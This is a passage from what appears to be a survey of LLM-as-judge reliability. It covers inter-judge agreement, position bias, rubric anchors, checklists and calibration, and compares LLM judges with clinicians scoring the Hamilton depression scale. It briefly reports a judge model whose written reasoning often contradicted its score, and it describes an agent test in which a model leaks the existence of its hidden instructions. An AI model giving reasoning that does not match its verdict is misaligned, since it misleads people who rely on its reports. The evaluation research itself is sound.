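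GPT-4.1-mini also gave lower scores, averaging 3.23 compared with Haiku's 4.37. This gap explains little of the disagreement, since Pearson's correlation, which ignores a constant difference between raters, was only 0.656, hardly above the alpha.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that Haiku's high self-consistency partly makes up for the modest agreement between judges. It does show that random variation in Haiku's scores isn't to blame. It can't show which judge is right, or that a different judge would have led to the same findings. The choice of judge changed the size of a difference even within this small sample. Completions from models trained on insecure code scored higher than those from models trained on secure code by 1.04 points with Haiku and by 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. (The sample was too selective for either gap to say much about the models.)

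### Four coefficients for one panel

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, used LLM judges and rubrics to train a small medical chatbot. To check the judges, they took 200 medical conversations, had a model write one answer to each, and gave the answers to a panel of six: GPT-4.1 (April 2025), two GPT-OSS models (August 2025) and three Qwen3 models (2025). Each answer had about 12 yes/no criteria, which made roughly 14,500 verdicts in total. The researchers report four coefficients:

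| Coefficient | What it describes | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pairwise kappa | Two judges' verdicts on single criteria | 0.439 |
| Single-judge ICC | One judge's score for a whole answer | 0.553 |
| Panel ICC | The average of all six judges' scores for a whole answer | 0.881 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All six judges' verdicts on single criteria | 0.999 |

The single-judge ICC is higher than the kappa partly because a whole answer's score combines about 12 verdicts, so some of a judge's errors cancel out. Errors on Hamilton items partly cancel in the total in the same way. The panel ICC follows from the single-judge ICC by the Spearman-Brown formula: 6 × 0.553 / (1 + 5 × 0.553) = 0.881.

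The kappa of 0.439 and the alpha of 0.999 can't both be true of the same verdicts. The kappa means that two judges disagreed about 56% as often as chance would predict, while the alpha means about 0.1% as often. Wang and colleagues attribute the high alpha to a large imbalance between yes and no verdicts, but imbalance usually lowers alpha, as it did in the earlier example of 100 mostly good outputs. Alpha for this panel, calculated in the usual way, should be close to the mean kappa. The 0.999 is probably a mistake, or it describes something other than the individual verdicts.

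The single-judge ICC of 0.553 is the figure to compare with the reliability of one clinician's Hamilton score. It is about the same as the 0.55 for Kobak's experienced but uncalibrated clinicians, but the tasks and the range of cases were too different to draw much from the similarity.

The six judges were also of very unequal quality. Kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.653 for the larger GPT-OSS model and 0.235 for the smallest Qwen3 model, so dropping the weakest judges would probably raise the average. But even the closest pair could disagree about which chatbot was better. Wang and colleagues had both GPT-4.1 and the larger GPT-OSS model score chatbots on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. Two versions of a small Qwen3 model came out in opposite orders:

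| Chatbot | Score from GPT-4.1 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.2 | 10.6 |

### Blank lines and paraphrases

A judge's score shouldn't depend on blank lines or on which of two equivalent phrasings a chatbot happens to use. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe software for testing this, which Dev and colleagues released through the research organisation RAND in February 2026. It works as follows:

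1. The developer supplies graded examples, the judge's prompt and the rubric.
2. A language model rewrites each example. Some rewrites should leave the score alone (extra spacing, a paraphrase, a longer or shorter version), while others reverse the correct verdict.
3. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.
4. The judge grades the results, and the software reports how often it gave the expected score.

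Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o (May 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The judges scored school essays from 1 to 6, and gave yes/no verdicts on chatbots' answers to dangerous requests from two safety tests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. These are the average shares of expected scores across the four judges:

| What the judge received | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
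| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original text, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| A paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| A longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| A version with the opposite verdict | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A judge fails the spacing test if it gives an essay the wrong score, even if it gave the same score before blank lines were added. The judges did about as badly on the original essays as on those with changed spacing, so the low figures for essays are not evidence that spacing affected their scores.

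Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes generally disrupt judges more than rewording does. Relative to the first row, that holds for HarmBench, where all three spacing tests gave lower results. On FORTRESS, however, the paraphrases caused the drop, which was 26 points. Each test used only about ten examples, so a few different verdicts could change these findings. A result of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. Counting how often each judge's score changed between the original and the rewrite, on a few hundred examples, would be more informative.

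Exact matches are also a strict standard on a six-point scale. When Dev and colleagues generated essays to represent every score level, the judges were off by an average of 0.23 to 0.48 points, and their scores correlated with the expected ones at 0.90 or higher.

### Swapping two answers

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The judges' release dates ran from April 2024 to March 2026. In the part of the study on consistency, 17 of them compared each pair of answers several times and in both orders. A judge that picks answer 1 when it comes first and answer 2 when that comes first has responded to the position. Here are some of the results:

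| Judge | Released | Alpha between repeated runs, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
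| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench when given the same prompt again, but more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench depended on the order of the answers. A developer who tested it only with repeated prompts would have thought it almost perfect. When the answers were swapped on MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts, nearly as many as Qwen 3 8B. But MiniMax M2.7 was also the least consistent judge on repeated prompts, so some of those changes were probably run-to-run noise.

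Norman and colleagues also measure position bias, as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the answer in position A wins. This is harder to interpret than the share of changed verdicts, because a judge that often calls a tie will pick position A less than half the time without favouring either position. If a judge never calls a tie, each pair whose verdict stays the same after the answers are swapped adds one win for each position, so the bias can't exceed half the share of changed verdicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro that limit is about 0.018, but the reported bias is 0.038, and ties are a likely reason.

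Norman and colleagues found that the length of an answer hardly mattered. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Researchers had reported much larger effects in 2023. However, Norman and colleagues used a single prompt, and they caution against assuming that the problem has disappeared.

### Agreement with the reference verdicts

All 21 judges also graded three sets of comparisons with reference verdicts. The third set, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers in which one is accepted as better.

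| Test set | Comparisons | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (experts' preferences) | 2,391 | 0.376, GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.511, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 350 | 0.271, Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) | 0.875, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| RewardBench (accepted and rejected answers) | 2,981 | 0.616, Qwen 3 8B | 0.898, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Judges that did well on one benchmark didn't always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, though the MT-Bench ranks mean little because the judges' kappas were so close together there.

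Norman and colleagues emphasise that percentage agreement makes judges look much better than kappa does. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it. If chance agreement were one in three, as they suggest, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. Even if chance agreement were one in two, kappa would be 0.70.

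The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that the experts called a tie, which the percentage leaves out and the kappa apparently includes. With chance agreement at one in three, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge and the experts agreed on about 67% of all comparisons. So the judge was fairly good at picking the winner when the experts chose one, but much worse at recognising ties.

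From these results the researchers derive a minimum set of checks for anyone who plans to use an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to percentage agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Present every pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored replies switched off.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
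5. If the alpha between runs is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks take little effort and would have revealed the problems with Qwen 3 8B. The second check would be more useful if it also reported the share of verdicts that change with the order. None of the five checks compares LLM judges with each other, so two judges could pass them all and still rank the same two chatbots differently. A developer who will run the judge at a higher temperature should also repeat the third check at that temperature.

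### Grading an agent's work

An agent's transcript can be very long, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 yes/no criteria. About two thirds of the criteria were for research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and the rest were for coding transcripts averaging 49,400 tokens.

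In one case, the criterion was that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused, citing a hidden rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the agent because it had protected the key, but it should have failed the agent for revealing the rule.

Two groups of people labelled every criterion separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808), after which the researchers settled the disagreements. The scores below average a rater's accuracy on criteria that the agent met and on those it didn't:

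| Rater | Released | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers, on average | | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best LLM judges came close to the human labellers in agreement with the final labels. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels started from theirs. Peng and colleagues also made agreement easier by removing criteria that were subjective, combined several requirements or couldn't be settled from the evidence.

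Two judges that each match the labels well can still disagree with each other. The human groups' 90.4% agreement and kappa of 0.808 imply chance agreement of 50%, so about half the criteria were met. If the same holds for the coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 10.6% of those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13.5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 21% of criteria, for a kappa of 0.58. If they mostly made mistakes on the same criteria, they might disagree on as few as 3%, but a second judge would then catch almost none of the first one's mistakes.

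LLM judges also differ in which type of error they make more often. Dev and colleagues edited agent transcripts to produce 16 in which the agent violated the rubric and 16 in which it complied. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly failed 1 compliant transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly failed 4. A panel of the best three judges was no more accurate than the best single judge. Dev and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of this test because its written reasoning often contradicted its score.

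### Newer models

The judges in all these studies came out before the second half of 2026, so current models may grade more consistently. OpenAI's successive models give some idea of what to expect. These are their results in Norman and colleagues' tests:

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench kappa | MT-Bench kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
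| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.606 | 0.457 |

Agreement improved a lot on questions with one correct answer, but hardly at all where the reference is people's preference. The newer model was also not always more consistent between runs. On MT-Bench, the alpha between runs was 0.955 for GPT-4.1 and 0.932 for GPT-5.4, and swapping the order of the answers changed 7.8% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11.4% of GPT-5.4's. Better reasoning should keep helping judges with questions that have a right answer, but much of what developers ask them to grade, such as whether a reply is warm or specific enough, is closer to MT-Bench.

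## Which rubric and calibration methods make LLM judges agree

Researchers can remove one part of an LLM judge's rubric, rerun the judge on the same outputs and see what changes, because the judge keeps no memory of earlier runs. This wouldn't work with a clinician, who can't forget a scoring convention after reading it. Often only one kind of agreement improves. A fuller rubric can bring a judge's scores closer to people's without making them more consistent from run to run. Rewriting a rubric can make judges agree more with each other but less with people.

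### A rubric with and without its anchors

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their dog died on Sunday and asks how to get through a talk on Thursday. The chatbot answers, "I'm sorry for your loss. Learn your opening by heart, and tell the organiser that you may need to pause." The developer wants warm replies, and the simplest rubric is "Rate how warm the reply is, from 1 to 5". An anchored version might look like this:

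| Score | Anchor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Belittles the user's feelings |
| 2 | Gives advice without mentioning them |
| 3 | Acknowledges them with a stock phrase |
| 4 | Acknowledges them in words that fit this user |
| 5 | Also adapts the advice to them |

"I'm sorry for your loss" is a stock phrase, which earns a 3. But the advice about pausing seems to allow for grief, which meets the anchor for a 5, so one judge may stay at 3 while another compromises on a 4. The anchors rule out the low scores but leave some disagreement about the higher ones.

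*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested what happens when this kind of text is missing. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (both from 2024), scored outputs from 1 to 5 on BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with detailed handwritten criteria. The full prompt contained the criteria and a reference answer that deserves a 5. Each judge scored every output five times, and the researchers correlated its average scores with human scores.

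| Prompt | GPT-4o: alpha between its runs | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Llama: alpha between its runs | Llama: correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| No criteria | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.555 |
| No reference answer | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.758 | 0.346 |

Without the criteria, both judges scored as consistently across repeated runs as before, but their scores now reflected their own standards for a good answer. A developer who checked only self-consistency would conclude that the criteria had no effect. Criteria and reference answers also partly substitute for each other. Removing them separately lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by 0.075 and 0.028, while removing both lowered it by 0.179. The drops were larger for Llama, the weaker judge.

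This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors, because the criteria included the name of the quality as well as the five score descriptions. In a further test, when Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, LLM scores matched people's scores at least as well as when all five were described, and self-consistency stayed high throughout. Middle anchors may add little because a judge can infer what lies between two clear extremes. They can also create conflicts, as with the stock phrase and the thoughtful advice. But the test didn't cover agreement between GPT-4o and Llama, and two different judges may well need the middle anchors more than one judge does.

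### The numbers on the scale

Developers of LLM judges have to choose a range of scores, as Hamilton did. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and ranged from toxic statements to news summaries.

| Scale | ICC between the judges' average and the people's average | ICC of the judges' average | ICC between GPT-4o and the people's average |
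| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.816 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.760 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.947 | 0.810 |

The choice of rating scale made almost no difference to how well the judges agreed with each other. Their agreement with people was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but the advantage over 0 to 100 was tiny, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B didn't show it. The evidence against the 0 to 10 scale is somewhat stronger, since every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people least when using it.

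Each benchmark contributed just 25 items, so the results for single benchmarks are rough. MT-Bench is an exception to the overall pattern because its best match was on the 0 to 10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 on the 0 to 5 scale). If 0.570 is treated as an ordinary correlation from 25 items, its confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.79, so the exception could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the study compares ranges of numbers and provides little evidence about how many separate levels a rubric should have.

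The high agreement between judges comes partly from mixing such different items. The ICC of the six judges' average was 0.632 on MT-Bench alone and 0.573 on news summaries alone. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single judge's reliability was only about 0.22 on MT-Bench and 0.18 on news summaries.

Scores from different scales are also not interchangeable. When the researchers converted each judge's scores to a common range, the ICC between the same judge's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that gap is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the judges ran at temperature 1.

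### Stable judges that measure the wrong thing

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, offer a way to measure an LLM judge's stability separately from its agreement with people. They adapt item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a pupil's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. The outputs being judged replace the pupils, with differently worded prompts as the questions.

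1. The judge scores every output with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.
2. A statistical model gives each output a single underlying quality, θ. It gives each prompt a threshold β for every score k, and a sharpness α: P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).
3. Prompt variation measures how much the spread of θ among outputs with the same score differs from one prompt to another. The researchers accept values up to 0.10.
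4. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. The researchers accept values of at least 0.70.
5. The researchers then compare the judge's estimated qualities with those from people's ratings.

If an output's quality is 1 unit above the threshold for a score of 3 and the sharpness is 2, its chance of scoring at least 3 is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If typos in the prompt raise the threshold by half a unit, the chance drops to 73%. In the model, this drop is due to the prompt, because the output hasn't changed.

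None of the seven judges passed both stability tests on every criterion. When judges rated AI-generated images, their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's. On text, the correlations were roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Rescaling the scores can help when a judge ranks outputs much as people do but uses the scale differently. It can't help when the judge responds to different qualities than people do.

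Choi and colleagues also tried several changes to a rubric for chatbot conversations. Its original instruction for engagingness was "Determine if the response is interesting or dull". In the detailed version, generic, minimal replies get low scores, and replies with useful information or thoughtful elaboration get high ones. The averages below are calculated from the published results for seven judges on three criteria (naturalness, coherence and engagingness).

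| Rubric | Prompt variation (lower is better) | Marginal reliability (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, three-point scale | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Detailed | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Original, five-point scale | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Original, seven-point scale | 0.25 | 0.93 |

Adding detail made the judges less sensitive to trivial rewording. Wider scales raised marginal reliability, but scales with more than five points brought no further gain. In slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Choi and colleagues report a larger increase, from about 0.71 to 0.93, but their original row includes two yes/no criteria that the rows for wider scales leave out.

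Part of the gain from wider scales is arithmetic, since a score out of five carries more information than one out of three. Marginal reliability also counts anything the four prompts have in common as real quality, including a mistake the judge makes every time. The researchers didn't compare the revised rubrics with people's ratings, so these results support detailed rubrics and five-point scales only as ways to make a judge more stable.

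Written reasoning did not further improve stability on average, although Choi and colleagues conclude that it did. It helped some judges but made GPT-4o-mini much less stable. Experiments by Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when the rubric is incomplete. With the full prompt, reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-4o's self-consistency or its correlation with human ratings. Without the criteria, reasoning raised its alpha from 0.818 to 0.909.

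Averaging was a more dependable improvement. For GPT-4o, the mean of five sampled scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.635 for a single score without sampling and 0.647 for a majority vote. When the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, averaging can record a value in between instead of choosing one, as a vote must.

### Turning warmth into yes/no questions

The anchored scale for warmth ran into trouble because it put acknowledgement and adapted advice on one ladder. Separate yes/no items avoid this:

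| Item | Verdict on the reply |
| --- | --- |
| Does it acknowledge the loss? | Yes |
| Does it mention the dog? | No |
| Does any of the advice allow for grief? | In doubt |
| Does it avoid belittling the user's feelings? | Yes |

The third item is in doubt because a speaker who is just nervous might also need to pause. The developer can settle it with a scoring convention: "Count advice that would help a grieving speaker, even if the reply doesn't connect it to grief." The item then passes, and the reply scores 3 out of 4. Judges now have much less room to disagree. But a reply such as "Your dog's death is noted. Allow for grief when you plan your talk" would pass all four items, though few people would call it warm.

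Several tools build such checklists automatically. CheckEval breaks broad criteria into questions, adds variations and then filters the list, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). *AutoChecklist* (2026) presents software with ten ready-made configurations, which differ in whether they use a reference answer, weight the questions or refine them afterwards. All these tools use simple questions to avoid the subjectivity of rating scales and the order effects of comparing two answers, although choosing the questions still involves some subjective judgment.

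The evidence that checklists make LLM judges agree more with human raters is mixed. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that they do not always improve evaluation. Even items that made evaluation worse often overlapped with items people had written, so having an expert write the checklist does not guarantee an improvement.

### One rubric against four more complicated methods

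In another study from RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods on the same judges. The simplest was a single prompt with a description of every score. The list-of-items method asked about each required element in a separate call and added up the verdicts. The researchers measured the average distance from experts' scores, shown here as a percentage of the scale:

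| Judge | Biology answers: single rubric | Biology answers: list of items | DNA-ordering agents: single rubric | DNA-ordering agents: list of items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

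On the biology answers, which had up to 22 required elements each, the list helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Small models may fail to apply all of a long rubric that larger models can handle in a single pass. But with only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On the agents' attempts to order DNA, the list made every judge less accurate.

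Splitting a rubric into weighted subcriteria did worse than the single rubric for all five judges on both datasets where the researchers tried it. GPT-4.1's error rate on dangerous requests rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. The weights came from 85 synthetic examples, so the weighting may have contributed as much as the splitting. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail made little difference on most essay gradings, but it raised error rates on dangerous requests to between 44% and 52%. Automatic prompt optimisation also relied on synthetic examples, and its results were erratic.

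Dev and colleagues emphasise that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this range compares their judges with weaker models given the same rubric, so it measures the benefit of a better model. The comparisons within each judge better support the report's title. The best prompt in those comparisons was a particular kind of simple rubric, an anchored scale. The study measured only accuracy against experts, so it does not show whether yes/no items make different judges agree with each other.

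### Fixed checklists and checked quotations

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, combine a checklist with two safeguards and a statistical correction:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software locks it, so that every output faces exactly the same text.
2. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and copies out supporting quotations. Ordinary code checks that each quotation really appears in the output.
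3. The code converts the average item score to the rubric's scale. If there are too few genuine quotations, it caps the result below the high scores.
4. A statistical model adjusts the results to match the distribution of scores that people gave.

For example, items scored 2, 2, 1 and 0 add up to 5 out of 8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 5 × 0.625 = 4.125, which rounds to 4. If high scores start at 4 and one of the required quotations is invented, the cap lowers the score to 3.

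The last step matches percentiles. An essay that ranks at the judge's 80th percentile receives the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores. This corrects for a judge that is generally harsh or lenient, or that crowds its scores into the middle.

The researchers then removed one part at a time. These are quadratically weighted kappas between GPT-4o-mini and people:

| Version | Student essays | Summaries | English learners' essays |
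| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Rubric not locked | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Quotations not checked | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| No adjustment to human scores | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |
| Plain prompt with the whole rubric | 0.432 | 0.260 | 0.315 |

Locking and quotation checking each added 0.01 to 0.05, while the adjustment added up to 0.46. Without the adjustment, the elaborate procedure did worse on student essays than the plain prompt, although Hong and colleagues list some form of calibration for the plain prompt too. Most of the benefit therefore depends on having human scores to calibrate against. Rao and Callison-Burch say this requires more than 200 scored examples per dataset, and the adjustment may not carry over to a new task or rubric.

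The locked checklist was also less sensitive to the order of the criteria. When the researchers reversed that order, the plain prompt's agreement with people dropped sharply on student essays, while the locked checklist's hardly changed. Adjusting two judges' scores to the same human distribution should also remove any difference in harshness between them, but this experiment measured the judges' agreement with people, not with each other.

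The researchers acknowledge that locking a rubric also locks in any flaws it has. Quotations are also better evidence for some criteria than for others. A judge can quote "I'm sorry for your loss" to prove that a reply acknowledged the loss, but no short excerpt can prove that an essay is coherent.

### Worked examples

Clinicians in training learn from practice cases with expert scores, and a developer can put similar cases in a judge's prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded chemistry answers, chosen to balance passes and fails so that the judge wouldn't infer that most answers pass. Accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

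On the synthetic chatbot conversations, removing three examples from the prompt lowered exact accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, and raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each setup only once, so differences this small may be noise. The choice of judge mattered far more. With identical settings, Gemini matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 19.4%. A majority vote of all three matched 57.1%, below Gemini alone.

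### Rubrics rewritten from inferred reasoning

Examples usually show which score people gave but not why. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct the reasons and use them to improve the rubric:

1. A reasoning model grades each text 16 times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep the first attempt that arrives at the human score.
3. A language model summarises ten of these explanations for each score into step-by-step grading instructions.
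4. Software collects short criticisms from 50 explanations for each score and groups similar ones. A language model then writes new anchors from the most typical.

The original anchor for a score of 2 on story complexity described a somewhat simple story with few elaborate elements. The new anchor adds that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. People had scored one story 2. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 1 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave it a 3 with the original rubric, but both gave it a 2 with the new one.

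The researchers tested the new rubrics on these two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two raters rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. These results are for rubrics based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

| Task | ICC among judges, old rubric | ICC among judges, new rubric | Tau with people, old rubric | Tau with people, new rubric |
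| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story complexity | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.428 | 0.512 |
| Story engagement | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.303 | 0.380 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.405 | 0.501 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| Correctness of chatbot answers | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| Average of eight tasks | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.316 | 0.361 |

The judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people both improved on average, but sometimes one rose while the other fell. On story engagement, the judges agreed less with each other and more with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old rubric had encouraged a bias that all the judges shared. On story complexity, with a rubric based on another model's reasoning, agreement among the judges rose to 0.771, while tau with people fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

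The inferred reasons may have little to do with what people were thinking, because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The rewritten rubrics therefore have to be judged by their results on new texts, where they helped modestly. For three of the datasets, the researchers also left out texts on which people disagreed strongly, which are the texts where a rubric is most needed.

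### Fine-tuning

Developers with access to a model's weights can train it on human scores. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small model of 8 billion parameters. Training on scores alone barely changed its average tau with people (0.197 before, 0.191 after). Training on scores with the inferred reasoning raised the average to 0.281, though tau on story engagement fell from 0.275 to 0.048. The four large judges had reached 0.316 with the old rubric and no training, so switching to a better judge would have helped more.

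Fine-tuning can still be more accurate than prompting with a few examples when the task is narrow and there are plenty of consistent marks to train on. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an accuracy of 86.8% on the chemistry answers for a small, older language model that other researchers had fine-tuned, compared with 80.7% for Gemini with five examples.

### Which methods have controlled evidence

A dash means that the comparisons above didn't measure that kind of agreement.

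| Method | Self-consistency | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written criteria with anchors | Little change | – | Better |
| A 0-to-5 scale instead of 0 to 10 | – | Little change | Slightly better |
| More detailed definitions | Less sensitive to rewording | – | – |
| Yes/no items | – | – | Mixed |
| Locked checklist | Less sensitive to reordering | – | Slightly better |
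| Adjustment to human scores | – | – | Much better |
| Worked examples | – | – | Small gains for some judges |
| Rubric rewritten from inferred reasoning | – | Better on average | Better on average |

The middle column, which corresponds to agreement between two clinicians, has the fewest entries. Only rewritten rubrics have direct evidence of making different judges agree more, and the average gain was modest. There is better evidence that set questions and anchors help clinicians agree on the Hamilton scale.

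Some common recommendations rest mainly on reasoning about how judges go wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch grade each criterion in its own call and let the judge decline to assess one, but they don't test either feature separately. The scoring convention for grief in the warmth example could plausibly help judges for the same reason that conventions help clinicians, but it hasn't been tested in a controlled experiment either.

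Most of these judges came out in 2024 or 2025. Removing the criteria or the reference answer lowered Llama's performance more than GPT-4o's, and item lists helped mainly the smaller models, so stronger judges may gain less from some of these methods. They will still need criteria wherever the developer's standard for a good answer differs from the one they apply by default.

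## Clinicians and LLM judges rating the same material

Clinicians and LLM judges usually rate different things, which makes their agreement coefficients hard to compare. In a few recent studies, both rated the same interviews or chatbot conversations. When the rating form asked about specific behaviours, LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as trained clinicians did. In a separate study of broad qualities such as empathy, three psychiatrists barely agreed with each other.

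### ChatGPT and the Hamilton scale

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, had ChatGPT-4o score Hamilton interviews with ten standardized patients, who are people playing a patient from a script:

1. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote the scripts, each with its own reference scores. The totals ranged from 2 to 27 on the 21-item version.
2. One nurse played the patient while another rated the interview without access to the reference scores.
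3. Software transcribed the recordings, and ChatGPT-4o scored each transcript three times in separate chats. The researchers averaged the three scores.
4. The researchers compared the nurses' and ChatGPT's scores with those in the scripts.

These are some of the ICCs with the script:

| Item | Nurses | ChatGPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed mood | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Guilt | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Late insomnia | 0.90 | 0.75 |
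| Retardation | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Weight loss | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Insight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Given how widely the scripts' totals varied, these ICCs imply that the nurses' totals typically differed from the script's by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 2. The largest differences were 2 points for the nurses and 6 for ChatGPT.

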